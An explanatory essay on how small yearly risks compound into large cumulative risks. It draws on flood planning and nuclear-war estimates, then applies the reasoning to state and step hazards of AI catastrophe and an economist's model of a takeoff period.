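# How small yearly risks of AI catastrophe add up, and over what period they should be judged

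## How does a small yearly risk become a large one?

Cumulative risk is the probability that something happens at least once over a period of time or a series of attempts. Insurers, flood planners and reliability engineers use it routinely. It also matters in AI safety because developers release one powerful model after another and people keep those models running for years. A chance of catastrophe that looks tolerable for one year or one new model can become large over many years or models.

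The worst outcome under discussion is an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, distinguishes two ways to report this risk. Period risk is the probability that the catastrophe happens within one period, given that it has not happened before. Thorstad mostly uses centuries, but the period can also be a year or a month. Cumulative risk is the probability that the catastrophe happens in any of the periods considered. The survival probability is one minus the cumulative risk, or the chance of getting through all those periods without a catastrophe.

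### Multiplying the chances of survival

Suppose the period risk is 1% a year. To get through two years, the world has to get through the first and then, having done that, through the second. The chance is 0.99 × 0.99, or 98.01%. A third year brings it to 97.03%. With a period risk p in each of n years, the survival probability is (1 − p)^n, and so

cumulative risk = 1 − (1 − p)^n.

Calculating the chance of survival first is easier, because catastrophe could come in any of the n years, whereas surviving the whole period means surviving every year.

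Engineers do the same multiplication for a machine that stops when any one of its parts fails. *Assessing Product Reliability*, a handbook chapter from the US standards institute NIST, gives the example of a computer with two microprocessors. Both must work, so the chance that the pair works is the square of the chance for one. This calculation requires the parts to fail independently, but the calculation across years does not require independence, because each year's risk already assumes survival up to that point. If the risk differs from year to year, the chance of survival is (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) and so on. Only the shortcut with a single p requires the same risk every year.

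| Yearly risk | 10 years | 40 years | 80 years | 1,000 years | Median wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.10% | 0.40% | 0.80% | 9.5% | about 6,900 years |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 3.9% | 7.7% | 63% | about 690 years |
| 1% | 9.6% | 33% | 55% | over 99.99% | 69 years |

If the risk of an AI catastrophe is 0.1% a year, someone who lives to eighty has about a one in thirteen chance of seeing one. At 1% a year, they are more likely than not to see one.

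### Why the yearly figures do not simply add up

Ten years at 0.1% come to 1.0%, which is what anyone would get by adding. One hundred years at 1% come to 63%, where addition gives 100%. (Another year would take the sum to 101%, so something has clearly gone wrong.)

The second year's risk only applies if the world survives the first. Two years at 1% therefore give a total risk of 1% plus 1% of the remaining 99%, or 1.99%. The difference from 2% is negligible, but it grows with each year added. By the start of the seventieth year, the chance that the world has survived is only about half, so that year adds about half a percentage point to the total instead of a full one.

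Adding up the yearly risks always overstates the total risk. When the sum is small, the relative error is about half the sum, so a sum of 10% is about 5% too high (the true figure is 9.6%). A sum of 80% is much too high, since the true figure is 55%. Adding is accurate enough for most purposes when the total is below about 10%.

There is a quantity that does add exactly. The hazard rate is the rate at which catastrophe arrives at a given moment, per unit of time, given survival so far. NIST compares it to a car's speedometer: a reading of 45 miles per hour describes this instant, and the next instant may be different. To get from there to a probability, cut each year into m short slices. With a constant hazard rate λ per year, the chance of catastrophe in one slice is about λ/m, and the chance of surviving t years is about (1 − λ/m)^(mt). As the slices get shorter, this expression approaches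 e^(−λt), where e is the constant 2.718…

If the hazard rate varies, its sum over time takes the place of λt. This sum is the cumulative hazard, H, and

cumulative risk = 1 − e^(−H).

Five dangerous years at a hazard rate of 0.02 a year add 0.1 to H, and forty calmer years at 0.005 add 0.2. The total is 0.3, which gives a cumulative risk of 26%, whichever period comes first. The formula also explains why, in the numbers above, 1% a year for a century and 0.1% a year for a millennium both end at 63%, since both bring H to about 1.

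The hazard rate and the period risk are almost equal when both are small, but the gap between them widens as they grow. A period risk of 1% a year corresponds to a hazard rate of 0.01005, and a period risk of 50% corresponds to a hazard rate of 0.69.

The median waiting time is the point by which a catastrophe is as likely as not to have happened. Setting the survival probability e^(−λt) equal to one half gives a median of ln 2 / λ, or about 0.69 divided by the rate. At 1% a year, that is 69 years. The average wait is longer, at 100 years, because some waits are very long, with about 13% lasting more than two centuries. So "once in a hundred years", though correct as an average, overstates how long the wait is likely to be.

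### The hundred-year flood

Flood planning is a familiar example of how a small yearly risk adds up. In the 1960s the United States government based its National Flood Insurance Program on the flood that has a 1% chance of being matched or exceeded in any one year, popularly called the "100-year flood". In *We had a "100-year flood" two years in a row*, the US Geological Survey (USGS) calculates that a house on the edge of such a floodplain has a 26% chance of flooding at least once during a 30-year mortgage.

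A "100-year flood" has a 1% chance of happening in any year, even if one happened the year before. The name leads people to expect such floods at regular intervals, but the gaps between them vary widely. According to USGS, a thousand years of records would contain about ten, with some gaps of 15 years or fewer and others of 150 or more. On the Embarras River in Illinois, the gaps between "10-year floods" have ranged from 4 to 28 years. In *100 year flood*, USGS prefers the term "annual exceedance probability", which makes clear that the probability applies to a single year.

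Officials chose the 1% yearly flood standard as a fair balance between protecting the public and regulating too strictly. A buyer told that the risk of a flood is "1% a year" and a buyer told that it is "one in four before you pay off the house" have the same information about the river, but they might well make different decisions.

The flood example also explains the sum that came to 100%. At 1% a year, the average number of floods in a century is exactly one. There is a 37% chance of no flood, a 37% chance of exactly one and a 26% chance of two or more. Adding the yearly risks therefore gives the average number of floods, while the chance of at least one is 63%.

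### No probability without a period

Converting a risk from one unit of time to another also uses the chance of survival. A risk of 1% a month leaves a 0.99^12 chance of getting through the year, so the yearly risk is 11.4% and the ten-year risk is 70%. A risk of 1% a year is about 0.084% a month, or one in 1,200. A rule that allows "no more than 1%" therefore permits more than eleven times as much risk if the limit is monthly rather than yearly.

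The same conversion works for long periods. Thorstad cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a 16.6% existential risk for this century, or about one in six. If the risk is spread evenly over the hundred years, an assumption made only to allow the conversion, it is about 0.18% a year, or one in 550. The yearly figure sounds much less urgent, though it describes the same risk.

A probability of catastrophe has no definite meaning unless the period it covers is stated. In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, a chapter on nuclear deterrence, Hellman refuses to use the phrase "the probability of a nuclear war" for this reason, and gives the risk per year. If the danger comes with each new model instead of with the passing of time, the yearly risk also depends on how many models are released. At 1% per model, a developer that releases one model a year runs a yearly risk of 1%, and one that releases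 four runs a yearly risk of 3.9%.

### A catastrophe that can happen only once

Extinction can happen only once, whereas a town can flood, rebuild and flood again. Reliability engineers use different terms for these two situations. Strictly speaking, as NIST notes, a hazard rate applies only to the first failure of something that can't be repaired, so it is the term that fits extinction. For a machine that goes back into service after each breakdown, engineers count failures over time and use a repair rate.

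For extinction, the useful measure is cumulative risk, which is the chance of at least one event over a given period. When a loss is recoverable, good years help offset bad ones, and a planner can use an average over many years to decide how much to set aside. Extinction leaves no later years to offset the loss, and because it can happen only once, "one catastrophe per century on average" does not describe a possible outcome.

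Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, describe an irreversible catastrophe as ruin, a term from the mathematics of gambling and insurance. A gambler who loses an entire fortune cannot keep playing. Mathematically, ruin is an "absorbing barrier", a state that a process cannot leave once it gets there. Someone might accept a tiny chance of ruin as a one-off, survive, and then face another chance just like it. The reasoning that justified the first risk also justifies the next, and a gambler who keeps accepting such risks is eventually ruined with probability 1.

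From this, Taleb and colleagues conclude that society should treat any genuine risk of total ruin as if it were inevitable, which is a stronger claim than the arithmetic supports. Ruin approaches certainty only if the exposures continue indefinitely and the risk does not shrink fast enough to keep H finite. In their own example, the risk is one in ten thousand per exposure. Ten exposures bring the total risk to 0.1%, and it takes about 6,900 to reach 50%. They are right, though, that studying a single exposure more closely will not show whether its risk is small enough, because that depends partly on how many more like it are coming.

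Everyday experience doesn't help much in judging such risks. Nick Bostrom observes in *Existential Risks* that cultural attitudes to risk developed through trial and error with wars, droughts and epidemics, which have struck many times. Nobody has been able to learn that way about a disaster that happens only once.

### Which number?

The choice of period seems to affect what people decide, even about familiar dangers. In the 1970s, when few American motorists wore seat belts, the psychologists Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein estimated in *Accident Probabilities and Seat Belt Usage* that about one car trip in 3.5 million ended in a fatal accident. Few people would buckle up because of a risk that small. But an American made about 800 trips a year, or 40,000 in fifty years of driving, and over that many trips the chance of a fatal accident was about 1% and the chance of at least one disabling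 injury was about a third.

The psychologists then gave 79 volunteers, most of them students, either the single-trip figures or the lifetime figures, which described the same risk over different periods. In the single-trip group, 10% thought the information would change their use of seat belts, while 39% of the lifetime group expected to wear belts more. Support for compulsory protection was 54% in the single-trip group and 78% in the lifetime group. The experiment is weaker than it sounds, because each set of figures came with a short argument, against belts in one case and for them in the other, and the volunteers were predicting their own behaviour.

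Thorstad gives a reason to doubt that the longer period is simply the honest one and that yearly figures are a way of hiding the total. Bostrom had argued that cutting existential risk by one-millionth of one percentage point would be enormously valuable, given how many people might live over the next billion years. Treated as a cut in cumulative risk over that whole period, this looks trivial but would take an immense change. For humanity to have even that small a chance of lasting a billion years, at a constant risk, the risk per century would have to be below two in a million, and many of the estimates Thorstad cites put this century's risk at 15 to 20%. The cumulative figure also includes risks in distant centuries that nobody alive today can do much about.

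A constant 0.1% yearly risk of AI catastrophe amounts to a 7.7% risk over eighty years and a 63% risk over a thousand. A developer could truthfully report 0.1%, and a critic 63%. This leaves open which figure should be used to judge whether the risk is acceptable.

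## Can the yearly rate be known, and does it stay the same?

A developer who reports 0.1% a year and a critic who reports 63% over a thousand years are using the same yearly rate. Both assume that the rate is known, that it will hold for the whole period, and that events in one year will not change it for the next. All three assumptions are open to doubt for a catastrophe that has never happened.

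Nuclear war is a good test case because the danger has lasted for decades and people have tried to estimate its probability. Since the 1950s, the United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, have relied on nuclear deterrence, in which each side refrains from attacking because the other could destroy it in return. Nobody has yet used a nuclear weapon in a war where more than one country had them.

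### The dispute Hellman wanted to settle

James Schlesinger, a former US defence secretary, said in 2009 that the United States would need nuclear deterrence "more or less in perpetuity". Robert McNamara, who was defence secretary during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, believed that relying on it indefinitely would destroy nations. Martin Hellman, an electrical engineer at Stanford, wanted to find out which of them was right, but when he looked in 2008 for estimates of how often deterrence could be expected to fail, he found none.

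The two men were really disagreeing about cumulative risk. If the yearly risk is constant and above zero, McNamara will eventually be right, but that could take a century or many millions of years, so Hellman thinks even a very rough estimate is worth having. He would accept a yearly risk of one in 100 million, about the same as that of an extinction-level asteroid. Over ten thousand years, that risk adds up to only 0.01%. At 1% a year, a child born today would more likely than not live to see a nuclear war. The two rates differ by a factor of a million, so an estimate that is wrong by a factor of ten could still settle the argument.

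### Breaking a war into steps

Engineers who assess a nuclear power plant cannot wait for enough meltdowns to count. Instead they list the sequences of smaller failures that could lead to one, estimate the probability of each step and multiply. This is probabilistic risk assessment. Hellman (2012), in *Optional Reading on Risk Analysis and The Cuban Missile Crisis*, explains how he applied the idea to a war that starts with a crisis over Cuba:

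1. Something happens that could set off a crisis. Hellman counted three such events in the fifty years to 2010: the American missiles in Turkey that led to the 1962 crisis, President Reagan's threat in the 1980s to blockade Cuba again, and the American plan for missile defences in Eastern Europe. Three events in fifty years is 6% a year.
2. The event turns into a major crisis. One of the three did, so he used 33%. Multiplying gives a 2% chance of a Cuban crisis each year.
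3. Someone uses a nuclear weapon during the crisis. He put this at 10 to 50%, which gives 0.2 to 1% a year.
4. The fighting grows into a full-scale nuclear war. He again used 10 to 50%, which gives 0.02 to 0.5% a year.

The multiplication is valid because each probability assumes that the earlier steps have already happened, but the inputs are much less reliable. At the usual 95% confidence level, three events in fifty years are compatible with a true rate of about 1% to 18% a year, and one crisis out of three is compatible with a probability of 1% to 91%. These ranges don't include the uncertainty about which events belong on the list.

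Hellman had no past cases to count for the third step, so he used estimates from officials involved in the 1962 crisis. President Kennedy put the odds of war at between one in three and even. His national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, put them at about 1%, and another adviser, Douglas Dillon, saw no real risk of a nuclear exchange. The yearly risk of nuclear use would be 0.02% using Bundy's figure and as high as 1% using Kennedy's.

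Hellman gave the two optimists little weight. None of Kennedy's advisers knew at the time that Soviet submarines near Cuba carried nuclear torpedoes, or that Soviet troops on the island had battlefield nuclear weapons to use against an invasion. Scouras (2019), in *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk*, is less sure that this matters, because Kennedy and Bundy could have allowed for such surprises in their estimates. That argument is stronger for Bundy than for Dillon, who admitted that not all the advisers had detailed information about what would have followed an invasion.

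Because the calculation covers only crises over Cuba, Hellman calls the result a lower bound on the risk of nuclear war from all causes. It is a lower bound only if his figures for Cuba are not too high.

### The estimate of 1% a year

Hellman later preferred a simpler method, which he uses in *Comments on NRC Study Mandated by Section 1674 of the FY2020 NDAA* (2020). He rules out yearly rates that are clearly too high or too low and keeps what lies between them. He rejects 10% because the chance of getting through sixty years without a nuclear war would then be less than one in 500. He rejects 0.1% because it would mean that current policies could continue for about a thousand years before a war. That leaves 1%, to the nearest power of ten, or a range of roughly 0.3 to 3%.

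The case against a yearly nuclear war risk of 10% is strong, but the case against 0.1% depends on how likely a major crisis is to end in war. There has been one crisis like that of 1962 in 66 years, so Hellman expects about fifteen in a thousand years and thinks at least one of them would probably end in nuclear war. Hellman (2022), in *Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis*, puts the risk of full-scale war in such a crisis above 10%. At exactly 10%, fifteen crises would give a 79% chance of at least one war, which supports his point. But one crisis every 66 years, with a 10% chance of war each time, gives a risk of only 0.15% a year. For such crises alone to produce a risk of 1% a year, about two in three would have to end in full-scale war. The argument gives good reason to doubt rates far below 0.1%, but little reason to prefer 1% to 0.2%.

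Hellman has also informally asked about a thousand people, and the vast majority agreed that 10% seems too high and 0.1% too low. This shows that many people share his intuition, but it is not evidence about the rate.

His three results are easy to mix up, because they cover different events and different causes:

| Event | Causes included | Yearly risk | Risk over 80 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of a nuclear weapon | Crisis over Cuba | 0.2–1% | 15–55% |
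| Full-scale nuclear war | Crisis over Cuba | 0.02–0.5% | 1.6–33% |
| Full-scale nuclear war | All causes | 0.3–3% | 21–91% |

If the last row is correct, Schlesinger was wrong, because even the bottom of the range gives a child born today about a one in five chance of seeing a nuclear war in their lifetime.

### How much do 66 quiet years prove?

People who want to leave nuclear policy alone often point to the decades without a world war or a nuclear war. In 2008, Hellman summed up their view as pride in "a record run" of 63 years without a world war. In his later chapter, he counts 66 years of deterrence without a nuclear war, starting in 1955.

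If the yearly risk had been 0.1%, the chance of 66 quiet years in a row would have been 94%. At 1% a year it would have been 52%, and at 3% it would still have been 13%. The run becomes very surprising only at a yearly risk of around 10%, where its chance would have been about one in a thousand. The quiet years are therefore only weak evidence for 0.1% over 1%, even though one rate is ten times the other. Someone who started out thinking the two rates equally likely should now think 0.1% a little less than twice as likely as 1%.

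A common way to report this kind of evidence is the 95% upper bound, the yearly risk at which a run of quiet years this long would have had only a 5% chance of happening. For 66 quiet years, the bound is about 4.4%. Dividing three by the number of years gives nearly the same answer. It would take about 300 quiet years to lower the bound to 1%, and about 3,000 to lower it to 0.1%.

The yearly rate is also hard to estimate from past survival. If a catastrophe would leave no survivors, anyone who looks back will find only years without one, however high the risk was.

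### What near misses add

Hellman compares each year to a coin toss in which tails means no nuclear war. Sixty-six tails in a row leave the odds of heads very uncertain. Near misses such as the 1962 Cuban missile crisis provide extra evidence, like seeing the coin teeter on its edge before it lands on tails.

Hellman's example from engineering is Concorde. The supersonic airliner had no fatal accidents, and looked like the safest airliner in the world, until July 2000, when one ran over debris that burst a tyre. The burst tyre ruptured a fuel tank, the leaking fuel caught fire, and the plane crashed. Before then, Concorde's tyres had been failing ten to a hundred times as often as those of ordinary airliners, and more than a tenth of the failures had pierced a fuel tank. A risk assessment might well have led to the fleet being grounded before anyone died. However, Hellman chose the example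 knowing how it ended, and a fair test would include aircraft with equally worrying faults that never crashed.

For nuclear war, the yearly risk is the number of near misses per year multiplied by the chance that a near miss becomes a war. Historians can roughly count near misses, but the chance that one becomes a war is much harder to estimate. According to a crew member, the captain of one of the Soviet submarines in 1962 ordered his men to arm the nuclear torpedo before another officer persuaded him not to fire it. Hellman thinks a probability of about 25% would be reasonable for its use, since one of the two officers involved wanted to fire, but two officers are a small sample.

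*Nuclear Deterrence as a Complex System* (Toton and Scouras, 2019) describes a B-52 bomber whose crew made a navigational error over Alaska in August 1962. Carrying at least three thermonuclear weapons, it flew about 1,300 miles on a course towards the Soviet Union, and was within 300 miles of Soviet airspace when a radar station in Alaska noticed and ordered it to turn. The incident can look alarming, because a small mistake nearly sent nuclear weapons into Soviet territory, or reassuring, because the radar station caught the mistake in time. Toton and Scouras point out that nobody has worked out how likely such incidents were to lead to nuclear war.

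A long list of near misses means that dangerous situations are common, but every one of them ended without a nuclear war, which makes it less likely that each was extremely dangerous. Hellman lists 25 worrying episodes since 1961 in addition to the Cuban crisis. Three were war games, which leaves 22. If each of those 22 had carried a 10% chance of nuclear war, the chance of getting through all of them without one would have been about 10%. At 3% each, it would have been about 50%.

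Near misses can also draw attention to the wrong places. Toton and Scouras argue that deterrence is a complex system, in which people, weapons and warning equipment interact in ways nobody can predict by studying each part alone. Such a system could fail without any single part failing. If so, neither a list of past incidents nor a chain of steps will include every route to war.

### How far experts trust these methods

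Asking more experts has not made the estimates agree. In 2005 the office of US Senator Richard Lugar asked specialists how likely a nuclear attack was somewhere in the world within ten years. The 79 answers ran from 0 to 100%, and only 18 people chose the most popular range, 1 to 9%. Scouras concludes that most of the experts must have been wrong, whatever the right answer is.

The US Congress later ordered a study of the methods themselves. The National Academies committee heard from Hellman, and *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) calls his order-of-magnitude approach intuitive and worth investigating further, but notes that it had not been tested much and was not a full probabilistic risk assessment.

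In its summary, the National Academies committee finds little direct evidence from which to estimate the probability of nuclear war, and doubts how useful an overall estimate would be to policymakers when the uncertainties are so large. It suggests that comparing the risks of different options may be more useful than estimating absolute risks. Scouras similarly concludes in *Reflections* that no estimation method is good enough alone, so analysts should combine what they can learn from each.

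Comparing risks helps with many practical decisions, such as which of two warning systems to buy. But it cannot settle the dispute between Schlesinger and McNamara, because a policy can be safer than every alternative and still be too dangerous to continue for a century. Judging whether a risk is acceptable over a long period requires an absolute estimate, even a poor one.

### Does it matter that the risk comes in bursts?

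The danger of nuclear war has clearly not been constant. Hellman thinks that the worst month of the Cuban crisis probably accounted for more than 10% of the risk since 1955, though it made up only 0.13% of the time. If so, the hazard rate in that month was at least about eighty times the average.

Changes in the level of risk are hard to track, even afterwards. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* has used the Doomsday Clock since 1947 to show how close it thinks the world is to disaster, but the clock changes only every few years. Scouras notes that the Cuban missile crisis happened while the clock was showing a declining risk.

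Hellman nevertheless uses a constant rate for the future, because nobody knows when the next crisis will come. This is reasonable even if the danger is uneven. Suppose that crises like the one in 1962 arrive at random, once every 66 years on average, and that each has a one in three chance of ending in nuclear war. Almost all the danger then falls in a few weeks per century, and no actual year carries the average risk. But those weeks are equally likely to fall in any year, so someone planning ahead faces a risk of about 0.5% in each future year, and compounding that rate gives the right cumulative risk.

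A constant yearly rate is no longer appropriate once there is information about when the danger will come. Hellman raised his estimate of the risk of nuclear war after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. He had previously compared the risk to Russian roulette with one bullet in six chambers and one pull of the trigger every fifteen years, or about 1% a year. After the invasion, he thought the world was pulling the trigger once for every year of the war, or about 17% a year. Even at that rate, the chance of avoiding nuclear war for three years would be 58%, so its absence in the first three years is only weak evidence that he was too pessimistic.

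A constant rate is also wrong if conditions are gradually changing. More countries have nuclear weapons than in 1962, and the weapons and warning systems have changed. The National Academies consider it unclear whether the overall risk is rising or falling. A constant rate might be a reasonable assumption over the next ten years but not over the next thousand.

Using the same figure every year also means assuming that each year's risk is independent of past events, but leaders may learn from a crisis. According to Toton and Scouras, one lesson of the 1962 Cuban missile crisis was that the superpowers should avoid direct confrontation, and this helped keep the rest of the Cold War stable. Hellman considered whether that lesson made his 33% too high. He kept the figure because two later events that could have started another such crisis suggested to him that the lesson had not been learned.

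### Why an uncertain rate lowers the total

Suppose experts think the yearly risk is equally likely to be zero or 2%. The risk over a century is then about 43%, the average of zero and the 87% that a 2% yearly risk compounds to. Compounding the average yearly risk of 1% instead would give 63%, which is too high.

If the yearly risk is zero, the world is certain to survive the century. If it is 2%, the chance of survival is 0.98^100, or 13%. The average of these two chances is about 57%, which leaves a cumulative risk of 43%. The rule is to calculate the survival probability for each possible rate before averaging.

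Compounding the average rate overstates the total risk because a catastrophe can happen only once. If the true rate is 2% a year, the world will probably have ended by the later part of the century, so the high rate in those years adds little to the total. Averaging the rates first ignores this and gives the 2% rate the same weight in every year. Mathematically, the survival probability is a convex function of the rate, so its average over the possible rates is always higher than its value at the average rate.

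The difference is small at first and grows with time:

| Years | Cumulative risk, certain 1% a year | Cumulative risk, 0 or 2% a year | Risk in the next year, 0 or 2% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 9.1% | 0.90% |
| 50 | 39% | 32% | 0.53% |
| 100 | 63% | 43% | 0.23% |
| 200 | 87% | 49% | 0.03% |

If the yearly risk is known to be 1%, the cumulative risk keeps rising towards 100%, but if there is an even chance that the yearly risk is always zero, the cumulative risk can never exceed 50%.

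The same thing happens with less extreme uncertainty. Suppose the yearly risk of nuclear war is equally likely to be 0.3%, 1% or 3%, the bottom, middle and top of Hellman's range. Compounding the average, 1.4% a year, over eighty years gives a cumulative risk of 68%, but compounding each rate separately and averaging the results gives 56%.

Peter Sozou analysed uncertain hazard rates in a general way in a 1998 paper on why people and animals prefer rewards sooner rather than later. If the possible rates follow an exponential distribution with average k, the chance of surviving t years is 1/(1 + kt), compared with e^(−kt) if the rate is known to be k. With an average of 1% a year, the cumulative risk is 50% after a century and 91% after a thousand years. In the same year, the economist Martin Weitzman showed that when the right rate for discounting future benefits is uncertain, the lowest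 possible rate matters most in the distant future. The same applies to catastrophe rates, because worlds with high rates are unlikely to last that long.

Uncertainty about the yearly rate makes the total risk lower than you would get by compounding the average rate. But people often compound their best guess, which can be far below the average, and the true total can then be higher than they calculate. Suppose someone's best guess is 0.1% a year, but they think there is a one in ten chance that the rate is 5%. Compounding the best guess gives a ten-year risk of 1%. Taking both possibilities into account gives 4.9%, about four-fifths of which comes from the 5% rate.

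The 43% in the original example is also less reassuring than it looks, because it is an average of no risk and an 87% risk, and the people concerned don't know which they face. Risk analysts call this uncertainty epistemic, meaning that it comes from a lack of knowledge and that research might reduce it. By contrast, no amount of study beforehand will improve the odds of predicting a fair coin toss. The National Academies add that research can also increase epistemic uncertainty, for example by uncovering a way to fail that nobody had thought of.

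### Learning from each year survived

The last column of the table falls from 1% to 0.03% because a rate of 2% comes to seem less likely, although the true rate never changes. A quiet year is certain if the yearly risk is zero and 98% likely if it is 2%, so each quiet year is slight evidence for zero. After fifty quiet years, the chance that the rate is 2% has fallen from 50% to 27%, and after a century it is 12%.

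This is an application of Bayes' rule, which multiplies the initial probability of each possible rate by the chance that it would have produced what happened. Someone who in 1955 thought the yearly risk of nuclear war was equally likely to be 0.3%, 1% or 3% would have expected a yearly risk of 1.4%. After 66 years without a nuclear war, they should put the probabilities at about 56%, 35% and 9%, and expect a yearly risk of 0.8%.

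So survival should lower the estimate, as the defenders of the record run believe, but in this example it reduces it by less than half. The size of the change depends on how uncertain a person was at the start. Someone who was certain of 1% in 1955 would have no reason to revise it now, because a run of quiet years can only shift belief between rates that the person already considered possible.

Other evidence can raise the estimate again. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2024), a follow-up to the earlier study, describes using the same Bayesian reasoning to revise a risk estimate after new information, such as a false alarm or a missed warning. A year without a war but with a close call may therefore leave the estimate higher than before.

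This learning also depends on the future being like the past. Two nuclear superpowers were rivals for most of the years since 1955, so those years are weaker evidence about a world with several. Similarly, how much we can learn about the next AI model from a few safe years depends on what it has in common with earlier models.

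## Does danger from AI build up with time, with each new model, or only once?

Every year that nuclear weapons exist adds some risk of nuclear war. With AI, it is less clear whether risk is added each year, with each new model, or only once.

The danger may build up for as long as powerful models are in use. The longer a model operates, the more chances it has to act against its developers' intentions. If the risk of catastrophe is 1% a year, the total risk over ten years is 9.6%, whether people use one model throughout or twenty in turn.

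Alternatively, the danger may come with each stronger model, when developers train something whose behaviour nobody yet knows. At 0.5% per model, twenty models carry a total risk of about 9.5%, whether they arrive over ten years or two.

The danger may instead come only once, during the transition to AI far more capable than people, and then end. If that transition carries a 10% risk of catastrophe, the total risk stays at 10%.

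All three pictures give a risk of roughly 10% for the first decade, but they differ on the second. If the danger comes from use or from each new model, another decade like the first brings the total risk to 18%. If there is only one dangerous period, and it is already over, the second decade adds no risk.

### State hazard and step hazard

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguished two kinds of danger. State hazard builds up for as long as a situation lasts. Step hazard, also called transition risk, comes from making a transition, however long it takes.

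Asteroids are the standard example of a state hazard. As EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* points out, an asteroid of a given size is more likely to hit Earth by 2030 than by 2029, unless someone learns to deflect it. That is a reason to leave a dangerous state quickly. With a step hazard, there is no general reason to hurry or to wait, and the better choice depends on the particular danger.

The EA Forum entry describes AI as perhaps the clearest step hazard. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) argues that soon after superintelligence (AI much smarter than the best human minds in practically every field) is created, either an existential catastrophe will have happened or a well-behaved superintelligence will be able to prevent any. Cumulative risk therefore jumps and then stops rising, and the size of the jump depends on how well prepared people are when they take the step.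 The paper's rough guess is that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each further year of safety research would lower that chance by about one percentage point. On this guess, waiting would reduce the step hazard, even though it increases state hazards.

Getting through a transition does not always end the danger, though. The world survived the transition to having nuclear weapons, but the weapons have been a state hazard ever since. A realistic account of AI should probably include both transition hazards and state hazards.

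### Adding the two together

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, combines them in a model of one AI developer. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, measures capability on a scale F that runs from 0 to 1, and writes the hazard rate per month as

hazard rate = [h(F) + k(F) × speed] × e^(−S).

Here h(F) is the state hazard, the danger per month of having a model of capability F in the world. The step hazard k(F) is the danger per unit of capability gained, and multiplying it by the speed of progress gives the danger per month. S is the stock of safety knowledge, such as methods for testing models or making them pursue the goals developers intend. Gan measures S by the protection it provides, so adding ln 2 (about 0.69) to it halves the hazard.

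To see how speed matters, leave safety knowledge out for a moment and add up the hazard by capability level instead of by month. The cumulative hazard is then

H = ∫ h(F) t′(F) dF + ∫ k(F) dF,

where t′(F) is the number of months spent per unit of capability. The first integral is the state hazard at each level multiplied by the time spent there. Speed has dropped out of the second. Going twice as fast doubles the step hazard per month but halves the number of months, so the total for the climb is the same.

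Suppose each generation of models lasts six months, the state hazard is 0.002 a month, and each move to the next generation adds a step hazard of 0.01. Each generation then adds 0.022 to H. Ten generations add 0.22, which gives a cumulative risk of 20%. If developers slow down so that each generation lasts a year, the state hazard's contribution per generation doubles to 0.024, and the step hazard stays at 0.01. Ten generations then add 0.34, which gives a cumulative risk of 29%.

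So slowing down by itself makes things worse. A complete pause has the same problem, because people go on using the existing models while it lasts and the same steps still lie ahead when it ends. Extra time helps only if people use it to learn how to make models safer. In the example, the slower path is safer only if that knowledge cuts the hazard by more than about 35%.

The equation may undervalue slowing down, because it treats the step hazard as independent of speed. *Superintelligence 27*, a set of reading-group notes on Bostrom's book, lists less opportunity to respond as a drawback of a faster transition. If a slower step gives people time to notice trouble and stop, k should fall as the pace falls. Gan's model includes this effect only to the extent that the extra months add to safety knowledge.

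### Three quarters of the danger in three months

Gan takes numbers for the model from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. The example covers a "takeoff period" that begins when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when AI dominates top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The group estimates that at full speed this period would last 18 months and carry a 75% probability of catastrophe, here meaning an irreversible loss of human control over AI.

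In Gan's scenario, capability rises slowly for about a year and then accelerates, because better models speed up the research that produces their successors. Capability reaches the halfway point after 15.1 months, and three quarters of the cumulative hazard comes after that, in the last three months. The monthly hazard rate rises from 0.0047 at the start to 1.20 at the end. A month at that final rate would carry a risk of about 70%.

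If the total risk is 75%, the risk in the first fifteen months is 29%, and the risk in the last three, if the world survives until then, is 65%. Anyone who assumed that the average rate from the first fifteen months would continue would expect a risk of only about 6% in the last three.

Gan (2026) acknowledges in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* that these inputs are assumed, not measured. The 18 months and the 75% come from the AI Futures Project, while Gan lists the share of the hazard that comes late and the even split between state and step hazard as the paper's own assumptions. If Gan dropped the assumed late share and treated every unit of capability as equally dangerous, half the hazard would still fall in the last three months, because the assumed acceleration puts half the progress there.

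The risk in this scenario also depends heavily on how much the developer learns. If the developer took twice as long over every stage and learned nothing extra, the risk would rise from 75% to 87.5%. But Gan also considers a case in which each month of ordinary safety research removes 8.3% of all later hazard. A year's pause at the start then adds only 0.018 to the cumulative hazard, because the early models are not very dangerous, and reduces the later hazard from 1.386 to 0.493. The total risk falls to 40%. This is not evidence that a pause would work so well, because Gan chose the 8.3% to reproduce the AI Futures Project's judgement that strict regulation would bring the risk down to about 40%.

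A late pause does much less good. Near the end of the takeoff period, the state hazard alone is about 0.6 a month, so pausing for a month would carry a risk of more than 40%. After month 15.9, a short pause with the usual amount of safety research increases the total risk. That result depends on the further assumption that the danger ends when the takeoff period does, perhaps because a very capable AI still under human control can help make its successors safe. The hazard rate in the main scenario therefore rises to a peak and then drops to zero. Gan's model includes both state and step hazard, but it also assumes that the danger has to be passed through only once.

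### Are ten models ten separate risks?

Suppose a developer plans ten models and puts the chance of catastrophe from each at 1%. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.99^10, or about 9.6%. If either all of the models would cause a catastrophe or none would, the chance is 1%.

Whether the risks are independent matters here, though it did not for yearly risks, because the developer estimated all ten before anyone could learn from how the earlier models turned out. If the models are either all safe or all unsafe, the first one carries the whole 1% risk, and once it has proved safe the other nine carry none.

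In an intermediate case, where half of each model's risk comes from a flaw that all ten would share and half from flaws of its own, the total is about 5.4%.

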